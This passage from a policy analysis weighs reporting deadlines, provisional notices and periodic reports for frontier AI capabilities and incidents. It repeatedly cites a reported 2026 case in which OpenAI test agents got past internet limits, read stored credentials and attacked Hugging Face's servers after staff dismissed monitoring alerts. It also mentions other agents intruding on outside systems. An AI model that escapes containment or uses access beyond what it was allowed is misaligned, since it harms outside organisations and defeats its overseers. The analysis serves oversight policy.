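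The evidence on theft is more indirect. During the same episode, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to part of the company's own cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets, such as login credentials. This shows that a leading developer's internal defences can fail against the kind of model it is testing, although it was not a theft of model weights. An outside attacker with the same access could have searched for the weights. Nobody can take back a stolen model, so a report is most useful before a theft, when government experts could still help the company improve its security.

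A developer can release a model very soon after finding that it has reached a capability milestone. OpenAI released Astra two days after announcing that the model had reached its highest level of cyber ability. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the Hugging Face attack, came out the same month, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). A developer can restrict a model after release, but by then many people have used it, and if the weights are free to download, the developer can't take them back.

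Rivals take longer to catch up, though the gap is shrinking. The UK's AISI found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, trailed the best closed models on cyber tasks by four to seven months. The gap had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The gap between closed models can be smaller. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts, as often as an early version of Mythos Preview had.

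The gap of four to seven months is roughly the time that software makers and network operators have to prepare before anyone can download a model with the same ability. A seven-day delay in reporting would use up 3% to 6% of that time, and a 90-day delay would use up 43% to 75%. Defenders would have somewhat longer if they heard of the ability before the first model's release, because AISI measures the gap between release dates.

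### What outsiders knew about the Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face did not know who was responsible for the breach when it announced it, which was before OpenAI did. The public learned about the earlier warning signs only in August and September.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May | OpenAI agents used two hijacked accounts to probe Hugging Face | Partly in August, more fully in September |
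| 26 May | Agents got past OpenAI's limits on internet access | August |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but staff let the test continue | August |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security systems raised another alert, and testing continued | August |
| 9–13 July | The attack took place | 16 July, from Hugging Face |
| 18–19 July | OpenAI staff began to see signs that an agent had escaped from testing | Late July |
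| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible | The same day |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) says that the company had reported the attack to law enforcement and still did not know which model the attacker had used. Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face that its own models were behind the attack.

Federal officials heard a little earlier than the public. OpenAI briefed the Trump administration before its announcement, according to an anonymous source in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ChatGPT owner says AI acted on its own* (2026). Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026) confirmed on 23 July that Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, had received a briefing. Members of Congress waited longer. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) were still asking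 for a briefing on 31 July, and in September Casar complained that OpenAI's written reply to his questions did not name any agency it had shared information with.

OpenAI's disclosure would have counted as prompt under a rule that started the clock when its staff first suspected their own models. Staff began to see the signs on 18 or 19 July, and the company disclosed the incident publicly by 21 July, within 72 hours. But the disclosure came eight weeks after its agents had got past the limits on internet access. The next table shows when a report would have been due if each warning sign had started the clock.

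| Warning sign | 72 hours | 7 days | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | 29 May | 2 June | 10 June |
| 27 June | 30 June | 4 July | 12 July |
| 5 July | 8 July | 12 July | 20 July |

The attack began on 9 July. All three reports would have been due before then under a 72-hour window, two under a seven-day window and only one under a 15-day window. This is a good argument for a short window, but it assumes that OpenAI would have treated the warnings as reportable. On 27 June the staff on call decided that they did not even need to stop the test, so they would probably not have thought to tell the government. A rule would have needed a trigger that left them no choice, such as any unauthorised access to the internet.

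Nobody can be sure that an early report would have prevented the July attack. OpenAI has acknowledged that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, the independent researcher who uncovered the full extent of the May probing, told Reuters that catching it then could have prevented the larger attack (*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses*, Claims Journal, 2026). He and OpenAI both found no evidence that the probing was part of the attack, so his argument is that OpenAI would have tightened its controls, not interrupted a plan already under way. Writing a report might have had the same effect, because senior staff would have had to read it.

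A report about the models' abilities alone would have added less. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (Barry, 2026) argues that expert assessments and public cyber tests had already led Epoch to expect frontier models to be capable of such an attack. Outsiders did not know that OpenAI's models were using this ability outside their tests, and a law that covered only milestones would not have required OpenAI to tell them.

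A reporting deadline doesn't help if the developer hasn't noticed the incident. Two people familiar with another incident, involving the software repository RubyGems, told Reuters that OpenAI's staff learned of their models' role only after an outside group had found it. In other cases, the companies knew, or could have known, earlier. Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). Australia's prime minister complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal that an agent had got into a government health statistics website on 18 June. The agent had seen no personal data, but the government couldn't check that itself until it knew about the intrusion.

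### How much does AI improve during a reporting window?

One way to judge a reporting window is to compare it with the pace of AI progress. If some measure of ability, such as the length of task a model can complete, doubles every *T* days, then it grows by a factor of 2^(*d*/*T*) during a delay of *d* days.

The newest published doubling times are around four to six months. METR released an updated version of its time-horizon measurements on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time in the original version as four months and reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially. For cyberattacks, The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives an estimate of 5.7 months by Lyptus Research, a safety research firm. AISI's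 estimate was 4.7 months in February 2026, down from eight months in its estimate of the previous November. Two later models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend predicted, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

A doubling time of 150 days is therefore a reasonable middle figure, and 120 days matches METR's four months. The table also includes 60 days, in case progress becomes twice as fast as the 120-day rate, and 30 days, an extreme case that no published measurement supports.

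| Doubling time | 3-day delay | 7-day delay | 15-day delay | 90-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 days | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.07 | 1.52 |
| 120 days | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.09 | 1.68 |
| 60 days | 1.04 | 1.08 | 1.19 | 2.83 |
| 30 days | 1.07 | 1.18 | 1.41 | 8.00 |

At today's pace, a deadline of 15 days instead of three makes little difference to this measure. The best models could complete tasks about 1% longer after three days and 7% longer after 15, and both changes are far smaller than the error in measuring any one model. With quarterly reports, the difference is larger. After 90 days the best models could complete tasks about 50% longer, and officials would be reading about an ability that the industry had already surpassed.

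The same formula gives the longest window that keeps growth below a chosen limit. For a limit of 10%, the window is *T* × log₂(1.1), or about 0.14 × *T*. That comes to 21 days when ability doubles every 150 days, eight days when it doubles every 60 and four days when it doubles every 30. A 15-day window would satisfy this limit now, but not if the doubling time fell below about 109 days.

These results depend little on the method used to analyse the test data. ErnestScribbler found that METR's doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. If the true doubling time were 135 or 165 days instead of 150, the factor for a 15-day delay would be 1.080 or 1.065 instead of 1.072.

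#### What the calculation leaves out

Progress is uneven. AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview, and only the newer one completed a second simulated attack that no earlier model had completed. A developer can therefore cross a threshold by updating an existing model, even in a week when the formula predicts a gain of 3%.

The calculation also measures growth in ability, not the harm a model does with the ability it already has. At a doubling time of 150 days, AI improved by about 2% during the four days of the Hugging Face attack. In that time, OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. If a model is already dangerous, the harm from a delay depends on how many copies are running, what they can reach and who is watching them. The formula includes none of these.

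The measurements also cover only some models and tasks. Kinniment and colleagues tested public models, and a developer's strongest internal model may be well ahead of them. AISI ran out of difficult tasks. Mythos Preview completed the six longest every time, so AISI could tell that the model was above the trend but not by how much. The doubling times also come mostly from software and cyber tasks, so they are a poor guide to how fast models' ability to help with biological weapons is growing.

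### Is AI speeding up AI research?

If AI is speeding up AI research, the doubling time will fall, and a window that is adequate today may soon be too long.

The best evidence of a speed-up comes from METR's study of Anthropic, published in early November 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a benchmark called AECI had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR also estimated that AI progress at the company as a whole was about twice the historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

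*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a forecast from the AI Futures Project, took these figures to mean that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. One way to get this number is to take 80% of one doubling, since 2^0.8 is about 1.7. The forecasters had not expected such a large effect so soon. Kokotajlo, one of them, previously gave even odds that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. He and his co-authors now think it will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

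The estimate warrants caution. METR had no decisive evidence that AI caused the acceleration, and the published study was so heavily redacted that outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. The estimate also covers only one company and ranges widely, from 1.3 to 3 times. A doubling time of 120 days would fall only to 92 days at the low end, but to 40 at the high end. Even these figures may exaggerate the change, because the latest doubling times already include some of the acceleration.

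Other findings suggest a smaller effect. An earlier METR study found that AI tools made programmers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought this was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported working about four times as fast with AI, on average. Both figures are for coding speed, and coding is only part of research. A company whose programmers work four times as fast may still have to wait for experiments to finish, or may choose the wrong experiments.

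In METR's November tests, models were still weak at this sort of judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One explanation, which Newsroom America takes from MIT Technology Review, is that developers can train models most easily on work that a computer can check, such as code and mathematics. It is much harder to reward a model for choosing a good research direction, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good. If judgement remains a bottleneck, research will speed up less than coding has.

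AI is probably speeding up research in at least one leading company, but the evidence doesn't support a doubling time anywhere near 30 days. Still, a law will have to last for years, and the doubling time could halve before Congress amends it. That is a good reason to let the regulator shorten the reporting window without new legislation, as the AI Incident Reporting Act would.

### What could a recipient do with an early report?

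An official who receives a report could arrange tests of the model, warn the people it might harm, brief Congress or try to restrict its use. These steps take different amounts of time.

#### Testing the model

Independent tests are slow compared with the reporting windows in most proposals. METR's time-horizon evaluation involves about 1,000 runs, which should in theory take a day, but METR needs at least one to two weeks because equipment breaks, tasks need repair and people have to review suspicious results. If a government institute needs 14 days for its tests, officials would have a result on day 17 if the developer reports on day 3, and on day 21 if it reports on day 7. A quarterly report could delay the result until day 104. Cutting the window from seven days to three would therefore save four days, while replacing a quarterly report with a seven-day one would save up to 83.

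In the United States, the job would probably fall to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which its parent agency, NIST, now calls CAISSI. It tests models and publishes the results, as it did for GLM-5.2, and has issued guidance on incidents during training and evaluation. Its methods are still developing, and NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra help people get from AI.

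CAISI is small for the work that a reporting law would give it. Its operating budget is $15 million, which IFP, a think tank, considers too little for its existing duties. If one specialist cost $300,000 a year in pay and overheads, the whole budget would cover 50 people and leave nothing for computing power. FedScoop reported that Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's sponsor, proposed an amendment to raise the budget to $100 million but withdrew it because he couldn't yet tell how much CAISI would need. The senior Democrat on his committee said she would have supported the amendment.

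CAISI also has little legal power. It works with companies through voluntary agreements, according to NIST's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)*, so a developer could report a finding and then decline to hand over the model. No statute establishes the centre, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argued that putting it into law would help protect it from political influence and from closure by a future administration.

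The UK's AISI has more experience of testing unreleased models for dangerous cyber abilities. It examined two versions of Mythos Preview because Anthropic gave it access. But it isn't always available, as the pause in its riskiest cyber tests showed. And AISI would see an American developer's report to the US government only if someone passed it on.

#### Warning people who could be harmed

A warning can go out much faster than a test result. If a developer reports a particular target or software flaw, the recipient can warn the people affected the same day, and they can change their passwords or disconnect a system within hours. This is the strongest argument for a very short reporting deadline, but it applies mostly to incidents, because in a milestone report the developer may say only that a model has become much better at breaking into networks. Officials can turn that into general advice.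 AISI, for instance, works with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which publishes guidance for businesses. But businesses may take weeks to follow it, so they gain little if the report arrives on the first day instead of the third.

#### Briefing Congress

Legislators can use a warning that comes days after the finding, but they can do little within hours. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) describes an April 2026 meeting between the companies and committee members. Rep. Garbarino said that such meetings help the committee identify risks and ask the right questions. Rep. Lieu and Rep. Moran proposed a bill requiring audits by accredited outsiders within days of the Hugging Face breach, according to Lieu's office, but the bill can't restrain a model until it becomes law.

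#### Restricting the model

The White House has shown that it can act quickly. In June 2026 it banned Anthropic from releasing its models to people who were not US citizens, and later told OpenAI to pause the release of more powerful models, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. It then lifted both restrictions. An early report might give officials better evidence for such decisions, and help them lift a restriction sooner if the danger proved smaller than they feared.

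Those restrictions applied to releases, so they would not have stopped OpenAI from testing the internal prototype that attacked Hugging Face a few weeks later. The FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend internal use in an emergency. For now, a developer that found a dangerous ability in an internal model could report it promptly and keep using the model.

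It is also unclear who in the government would read the report. In September Axios reported that companies still did not know how they should approach the government before releasing a model, or who would review it. A 24-hour deadline would accomplish little if the report then spent two weeks moving between offices. The government could gain more time by naming an office to receive reports, staffing it with people who can understand them, and agreeing with developers in advance on how it would get access to a model.

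## Can a quick provisional notice and a later confirmed report resolve the conflict?

A developer that waits to confirm a milestone may report it weeks late, but one that reports its first striking result will often be wrong. Staged reporting is meant to avoid both problems. The developer sends a short provisional notice within days of the first credible result, then a confirmed report once it has checked that result. A final analysis can follow when staff understand how the model gained the ability, or why the test result was wrong.

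A provisional notice can be accurate even if the milestone turns out not to be real. Suppose a developer writes that its model took over a test network on 4 March and that staff have not yet ruled out a fault in the test. That statement stays true whatever a rerun shows.

### What each report would contain

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* suggests that a capability report include details such as the model's identity, the results of every relevant test, current and planned safeguards, and the computing power used in training. That is too much for a first notice, but most of it would suit a confirmed report. The proposal would leave out the model's architecture, training data and training methods, because this information is commercially sensitive and thieves could use it to build a competing system.

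| | Provisional notice | Confirmed report |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | The suspected milestone, the test and the result, in a few sentences | Results of all later tests, including those that found nothing |
| Date | When staff saw the first credible result | When staff completed each check |
| Doubts | Known weaknesses, such as having only one run | How staff investigated each weakness, and what they still don't know |
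| Model | Its name, who is using it and any planned release date | Training compute, and related models that may have the same ability |
| Safeguards | Urgent steps already taken | Current and planned safeguards |
| Next step | A contact person, the planned checks and when they should end | Whether the developer confirms the finding, withdraws it or leaves it open |

Staff should know almost everything in the middle column on the day of the test. Officials can use the line about who is using the model to judge how urgent a doubtful result is. If only three testers have access, officials can probably wait for a rerun, but if a release is planned for next week, they may want to ask questions immediately.

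Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, developers would have to report the date or approximate period in which they discovered the relevant information. They would not have to say whether a finding is confirmed. The Commerce Department could and should add this requirement by regulation, because officials would otherwise have to guess from the report's wording whether a finding is confirmed.

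### When a finding changes or never settles

A developer should have to correct a notice promptly if it learns something that makes the finding much more or less serious. To withdraw the notice, it should have to explain the first result, for instance by showing that the model had found the answers online. A second test that finds nothing is not enough, because it may have missed a real ability. The government should keep the original notice alongside the withdrawal so that it can reopen the matter if similar evidence appears.

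Some findings will remain unconfirmed for months. The AI Incident Reporting Act requires supplemental reports only as "additional material information" becomes available, so a developer that stopped testing would have nothing to add. The Commerce Department could demand records and testimony to check whether the developer had complied, but it would first need a reason to investigate.

The law therefore has to specify what happens to a provisional notice that is neither confirmed nor withdrawn. If it lapsed after a set time, developers would gain by leaving their tests unfinished. If it counted as confirmed after that time, the government would collect unverified milestones, and developers might rush to withdraw notices before the deadline.

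A better rule would set a date by which the developer must confirm the finding, withdraw it or declare it unresolved. A developer that declared it unresolved would have to name the test that could settle the question and explain why it hadn't run that test. The government could then run the test or ask an outside evaluator to do so. Until someone settled the question, the developer would send regular updates and either treat the finding as real when choosing safeguards or explain why it had not. OpenAI voluntarily took a similar precaution in August 2026, when it tightened security around Astra before it was sure what the model could do.

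An open notice should also carry over to the model's successors. Otherwise a company that replaced its models every two months might never have to confirm a capability that took three months to verify.

### The proposal for a 24-hour notice

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposed that developers report serious incidents to a US government agency immediately, and within 24 hours at the latest. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured, evidence-based argument that the model does not threaten national security. Any event that weakened a claim in that case would count as an incident. The developer would report it by phone or on a short form describing what happened, its effects and the developer's response.

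The 24-hour limit exists mainly because officials may have to contain the harm. In one of Ortega's examples, a developer discovers that someone has used its model to write deceptive emails to employees of an electricity grid. It phones the agency six hours later with what it knows about the attacker, and the agency warns the grid's operators. The investigation into the cause starts 20 days after that. Ortega also points to existing rules in other fields, such as the one giving US laboratories 24 hours to tell the National Institutes of Health when a genetically engineered organism escapes containment.

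Ortega accepts that a developer may struggle to understand an incident in detail within 24 hours, and may even need time to consult experts about whether the event counts as an incident. Ortega still considers 24 hours a fair balance between this difficulty and the need to contain harm.

#### Does the argument extend to capabilities?

The proposal covers only publicly released models, although Ortega notes that developers could write similar cases for internal ones. Its definition of an incident already includes some capability findings. For example, a national security case might claim that a model cannot help novices attack computer networks, and testers with better tools might later find that it can. The developer would have to report that finding because it weakens the claim, even if nobody had attacked anything.

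An advantage of this definition is that the developer decides in advance what would count as news, but it also gives developers a reason to make as few claims as possible. Ortega suggests that the agency could review each case before release to check that it contains the basic claims, but does not say how strong the evidence must be to "weaken" one. That question matters more for capabilities than for attacks, because it is unclear whether a single odd test score would be enough.

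The argument for 24 hours is much weaker for capabilities, because a new test result usually gives officials nothing to contain. The hypothetical cyber case in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* is a better guide. A company discovers during training that its model can exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. It tells the government, which verifies the result and helps the company find and fix the flaws. A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model, but its attacks have little effect. If the company had reported on day 3 instead of day 1, defenders would have lost about half a percent of that year. The proposal recommends legal reporting deadlines for developers but does not suggest a number of days.

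The broader argument for early notice also applies to capabilities. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments need mandatory capability reports before anyone builds a catastrophically dangerous model, since a company could otherwise train and release one without officials knowing it existed. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes companies' promises to notify governments as a way to give regulators time to prepare. A notice within several days would serve both purposes. The 24-hour limit makes sense for a capability only if there are also signs of immediate danger, such as misuse, theft or a model acting outside the company's systems.

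### Ten first alarms

Suppose developers get ten first alarms, and six of them are real. A second, independent test then detects 90% of the real milestones and repeats 15% of the false alarms. At these rates, a second alarm raises the chance that a milestone is real from 60% to 90%. The table compares a single report after the second test with a staged scheme. A "milestone-day" is one day on which officials don't know about one real milestone.

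| Expected result | One report on day 30 | Notice on day 3, second report on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Real milestones that officials hear about | 5.4 | 6 |
| Milestone-days before they hear | 162 | 18 |
| Unfounded first reports | 0.6 | 4 |
| Unfounded notices later withdrawn | None | 3.4 |

With a single report, 5.4 milestones go unreported for 30 days each, a total of 162 milestone-days. The other 0.6 would go unreported indefinitely because the second test missed them. With early notices, the total wait for all six falls to 18 milestone-days, but developers also send four unfounded notices.

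Developers might withdraw about four notices after the second test, of which 3.4 would be unfounded and 0.6 real. About one withdrawal in seven would therefore be a mistake, so a developer should have to explain the first result before withdrawing the notice. If half of the false alarms came from a fault that both tests share, developers would withdraw only 1.7 of the four unfounded notices they had filed and wrongly confirm the other 2.3.

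Most of the gain comes from giving notice well before day 30. Moving the first notice from day 3 to day 1 would save only 12 more milestone-days. A notice on day 7 would save 24 fewer than one on day 3, but might be better if the extra four days let staff rule out two of the false alarms by reading the test records.

#### When is the early notice worth it?

Suppose an unfounded notice costs *f*, and each day of earlier warning about a real milestone prevents harm worth *h*. If a share *p* of alarms is real and confirmation takes *C* days, a notice on day 3 is worthwhile when

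*p* × (*C* − 3) × *h* > (1 − *p*) × *f*.

The next table shows how long confirmation must take before the benefit of an early notice exceeds its cost. It uses invented dollar amounts and assumes that 60% of alarms are real.

| Harm prevented by each day of warning | Unfounded notice costs $50,000 | Unfounded notice costs $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 36 days | About 9 years |
| $10,000 | 6 days | 336 days |
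| $100,000 | 3 days | 36 days |

The $50,000 might cover a few weeks of staff time at the company and the government. At that cost, a notice about a serious milestone is worthwhile almost whenever the developer can't confirm the finding by day 3, while one about a minor milestone is worthwhile only if confirmation takes more than five weeks. The $5 million might be the cost of delaying a product's release unnecessarily. A staged scheme therefore works best if officials respond to unconfirmed findings with inexpensive steps, such as questions and tests.

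The case for an early notice is strongest for the biological milestone, because the possible harm is extreme and confirmation takes months. Automated AI research takes as long to confirm, but an early notice is worth less if officials can't use the time. Staff can confirm an attack on an up-to-date browser within hours, so the developer can skip the provisional notice and send one confirmed report.

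The benefit of provisional notices also depends on the share of alarms that are real. If 60% are real, the scheme in the first table saves about 40 milestone-days for each unfounded notice. If only 24% were real, as might happen with a weaker model, it would save fewer than nine. A law could therefore require provisional notices only for each developer's most capable models.

All these benefits depend on officials doing something useful before confirmation. If they only wait for the second report, *h* is zero and the notice achieves nothing. But if they start a two-week test as soon as the notice arrives, they will have an independent result almost two weeks before the developer's confirmed report.

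### Objections to provisional notices

#### Too many weak notices

Officials could receive so many weak notices that they overlook an important one. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* expected 100 to 1,000 reports a year, mostly from five to ten companies at first. It estimated that an office of 15 people could sort them and pass them on for about $8 million a year. At 1,000 reports a year, each person would handle a little more than one a week. That budget excludes model testing but is already more than half of CAISI's.

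The number of provisional notices could be near or below the bottom of that range. Ten companies that each tested for three milestones every quarter would produce 120 results a year. If 30% of those results were alarms and 60% of the alarms were real, officials would receive 36 notices, about 14 of them unfounded. Weekly tests at the same rates would produce 468 alarms, but many would repeat an earlier alarm about the same model. Each developer should therefore keep one open notice per model and milestone and add new results to it.

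Vague rules could still lead companies to report almost everything to avoid penalties, as cautious organisations do with data breaches. Many of the experts interviewed for the proposal thought existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague.

Incident reports could add to the problem if the same office receives them. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, the bill would require a federal report within 72 hours whenever a model breaks out of its test environment. Officials could sort both kinds of report much as CISA sorts software flaws, by assigning each one a response such as "Track", "Attend" or "Act".

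With clear thresholds and enough staff, the office should be able to handle the volume of reports. If Congress creates the reporting duty but doesn't fund the office, it will have more reports than it can handle.

#### Hasty work by safety staff

The people who have to write a notice may also be the ones checking whether the result is real. A 24-hour deadline could make them choose between reading the test records and filling in a form that the company's lawyers review sentence by sentence.

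The best reply is to ask for very little. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a voluntary reporting system for AI incidents and dangerous capabilities, with forms that would "allow maximum information but require as little as possible". If each of the 36 notices took four hours to write, as a nuclear operator's quick notice can, the ten companies would spend an average of about 14 hours a year each on them. Setting the deadline in business days would also spare staff from writing notices over a weekend.

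Officials could still create much more work by asking questions. They should send any questions to one named contact and, unless the danger is urgent, only after the developer has finished its first planned check.

The objection applies more strongly to the second report. Thirty days may be too short for staff to finish a proper trial of a biological finding, and a strict deadline could push them to confirm or withdraw it carelessly. Letting them declare the finding unresolved removes most of that pressure, though managers may still prefer a quick withdrawal to months of updates.

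#### Legal exposure

A company's lawyers may want to delay a notice until they are sure of every word, in case someone later uses it against the company in court.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed protecting companies from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme, according to a summary by IAPS, a think tank. It paired this protection with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. A provisional notice needs both, because a company should not suffer for an honest mistake or be able to hide a strong result behind vague wording.

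The AI Incident Reporting Act offers much of this protection. It bars the use of a report as evidence against the developer and provides that submitting one does not waive trade secret protection or the confidentiality of legal advice. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) excuses a developer's inaccurate statements if they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, but only in the public reports it must publish when it releases a model. The same exception would suit provisional notices. The bill would also let state attorneys general receive incident reports and sue over violations of its reporting rules. If they also received provisional notices, many more prosecutors could read a company's early doubts.

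Someone suing the company could still seek the original test records and internal messages, but those would exist even without a notice, so the notice adds little risk.

Staged reporting can also help when confirming a finding may be a crime, a problem that *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* points out. If a model works out classified facts about nuclear weapons, a tester who receives them might risk prosecution. A company also can't lawfully make an illegal drug to prove that a model's design for it works. With a provisional notice, the developer could stop at the first sign of such a capability and ask the government to finish the check.

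The objection therefore applies mainly where a law requires early notices without protecting them. Even under a protective law, lawyers will probably delay some notices, at least until courts have applied it.

#### Officials acting on a false alarm

A government that receives an unconfirmed notice might block a release or order a company to stop using a model. At the rates in the ten-alarm example, acting on such notices would be a mistake four times in ten. This danger is realistic, since the White House restricted releases by Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 and later lifted the restrictions.

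Officials can reduce this risk by checking a finding before they escalate it. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* describes a hypothetical cyber case in which CISA verifies the company's result before informing the National Security Council. A law could also allow only limited responses to a provisional notice, such as testing the model, asking questions and helping the company improve its security. Officials could restrict the model only with a confirmed report, their own test result or separate evidence of imminent harm.

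This safeguard would sometimes delay a justified restriction. If the provisional notice concerned a pandemic weapon and the company planned to release the model the next day, officials would have good reason to act on a 60% chance that the finding was correct. The law would need an emergency exception, and officials under political pressure might apply it too broadly. The AI Incident Reporting Act does not address the problem, because it lets agencies use any report, confirmed or not, to prevent a risk to national security.

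A leaked notice could cause similar trouble by alarming customers or showing attackers where to look, and the later withdrawal might attract less attention than the leak. The FRONTIER Act would restrict incident reports to staff with a specific need to know, and provisional notices should have at least the same protection.

Officials might also start ignoring notices after several false alarms. Publishing anonymous yearly totals of confirmed, withdrawn and unresolved notices would help by showing officials and Congress how often early warnings had proved right.

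The risk of overreaction is the hardest of the four objections to answer. A reporting law can limit how officials use a notice, but it may not stop a government from using its powers under other laws. If officials block a release over a false alarm, developers will have a strong reason to send their next notices late or word them vaguely.

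## Could periodic reports or standing access replace a deadline?

A reporting deadline applies only if a developer finds a new ability and recognises it as a milestone. Governments could instead collect reports on a fixed schedule, require companies to host outside evaluators, or require them to do nearly all their research in public. All three would give developers less control over when outsiders learn of a new ability.

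### Quarterly reports

One argument for quarterly reports is that they avoid problems with rules that require safety information before a release. Companies are often in a rush to launch, so if a safety report can delay a product, managers will press staff to finish it on time even if the work suffers. A late quarterly report would not delay a launch, so staff would have less reason to rush the work. Rules tied to release also miss models that are never released, and they may encourage companies to treat the period before release as safe. Much of the danger comes during that period, while only the company's staff can use the model.

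These are good objections to release rules, but they apply much less to a deadline that starts with a finding, since a short notice need not delay a launch either. Fixed dates can also cause rushing, which is partly why Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six.

A quarterly rule must also specify which unreleased models to include. It might cover any model clearly more capable than the company's public ones once staff have used it for 30 days. A model that entered internal use 29 days before one report would then not appear until the next, about 119 days after staff began using it. If companies could also hold back details for 60 days to protect their launch plans, those details could go unreported for almost six months.

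A delay of a few months is acceptable only if progress is steady enough that tests of last quarter's model are good evidence about this quarter's. The company's safeguards must also already be adequate for any model it might train in the next several months, ideally six.

Both conditions would fail if AI greatly accelerated AI research, and developers would then have to report more often. To keep the growth in ability between reports constant, the reporting interval has to shrink in proportion to the doubling time. If 90 days is acceptable when ability doubles every 150 days, the interval should fall to 36 days when ability doubles every 60 days, and to 18 days when ability doubles every 30. Progress can also jump without a lasting change in pace, as it did when Mythos Preview exceeded the existing trends in cyber ability.

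Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, argue that a fixed schedule is probably simpler to enforce, because officials can see whether a report has arrived. Officials could learn more from reports triggered by a change, but these rely on developers to monitor themselves. They therefore propose a report after any significant change in internal use or every 90 days, whichever comes first. One of the proposal's four priority questions is how internal models' abilities differ from those of public models, including any sudden advance in areas such as cyberattacks.

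Outsiders would still struggle to check the answers. Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, since each report leaves a written record that could later embarrass them. That may deter false statements, but a company can still use cautious or vague wording that is hard to call false.

Independent review would help, but it takes time. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that developers publish regular risk reports and have at least one qualified evaluator publish a review of them. METR published its review of Anthropic's February 2026 report on 8 May, more than two months later.

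### A report when staff start using a model

Delaney and colleagues propose requiring a risk report whenever a substantially more capable or riskier model enters internal use. The developer would have to argue, with evidence, that using the model is acceptably safe. This "safety case" would cover whether the model or a malicious employee could cause harm, whether either would be inclined to, and whether the company's controls would leave them an opportunity.

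The developer would then ask three questions about its internal systems:

- Does the system pose a higher risk than any the company has released?
- If so, does it invalidate all or part of the existing safety case?
- If not, have three months passed since the last report?

A company that answered "yes" to the second question would have to provide an update within 14 days, and a company with no safety case would automatically answer "yes". The quarterly report is a backstop for small changes that add up. The length of each report would depend on how much the risk had grown, and developers could reuse recent tests that were still valid.

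The start of internal use is easier to date than the discovery of an ability, because someone has to give staff access. If the 14 days had started when staff began using Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report would have been due on 10 March 2026, four weeks before the public announcement. The deadline would have applied without anyone first deciding that the model had crossed a cyber threshold.

The company would still have to judge whether the new model was substantially more capable or riskier. Deciding when internal use begins is harder. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were under internal evaluation, and a company might argue that testing a model isn't using it. A law should therefore count any test in which a model can act on real computers as internal use, or limit how long testing can continue without a report.

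Changes to an internal model may also have no clear starting date, because developers retrain models, give them new tools and replace them with short-lived variants. If staff discover a dangerous ability two months after the first report, the date of internal use can't determine when they should report it. The 14-day update could cover the discovery, but only once the company recognised that its safety case had failed, which again requires deciding when the company knew.

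### Evaluators inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "embedded evaluators", outsiders with ongoing access much like an employee's. He wrote that they should check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. He compared them with the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, he made them one of five principles for legislation.

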